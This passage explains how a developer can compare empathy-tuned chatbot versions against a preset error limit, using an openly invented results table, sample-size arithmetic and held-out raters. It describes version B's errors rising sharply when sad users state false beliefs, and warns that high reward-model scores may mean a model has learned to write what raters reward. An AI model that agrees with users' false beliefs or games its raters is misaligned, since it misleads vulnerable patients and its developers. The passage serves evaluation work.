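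The same principle works for choosing between finished models. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a limit on errors, such as no more than 2 percentage points above the original model in any condition. The test should include users who are sad and users who state a false belief, because plain questions can miss most of the damage. These results are invented:

| Version | Errors on plain questions | Errors when a sad user states a false belief | Empathy, rated by recipients (1–5) |
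|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 14% | 3.4 |
| A | 10% | 15% | 3.9 |
| B | 11% | 26% | 4.4 |
| C | 11% | 16% | 3.6 |

Version B has the highest empathy score and looks fine on plain questions, but it far exceeds the limit when a sad user is mistaken. Versions A and C are both within the limit, and A is better than C in every column, so the developer can choose A without deciding how many errors a point of empathy is worth. If C had scored higher than A for empathy, the developer would have had to judge whether the gain justified one more error in every hundred answers, and could have explained that choice to the clinic buying the chatbot.

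Checking a limit of 2 points requires a large test. When two versions each get about 10% of questions wrong, a comparison based on 500 questions has a margin of error of nearly 4 points. Reducing that margin to 2 points takes about 1,700 questions, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same questions. The *Nature* study had enough data to measure its average effect precisely, but a clinic that tries 50 questions would be unlikely to notice a 7-point increase in errors.

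The final empathy ratings should come from people whose ratings played no part in training. A high score from the original raters or reward model may only mean that the chatbot has learned to write what they score highly. The accuracy test should also use new questions. If the developer tests twenty versions and picks the best, that version's score will be partly luck, so a new set of messages will give a fairer estimate of how it will do with patients.
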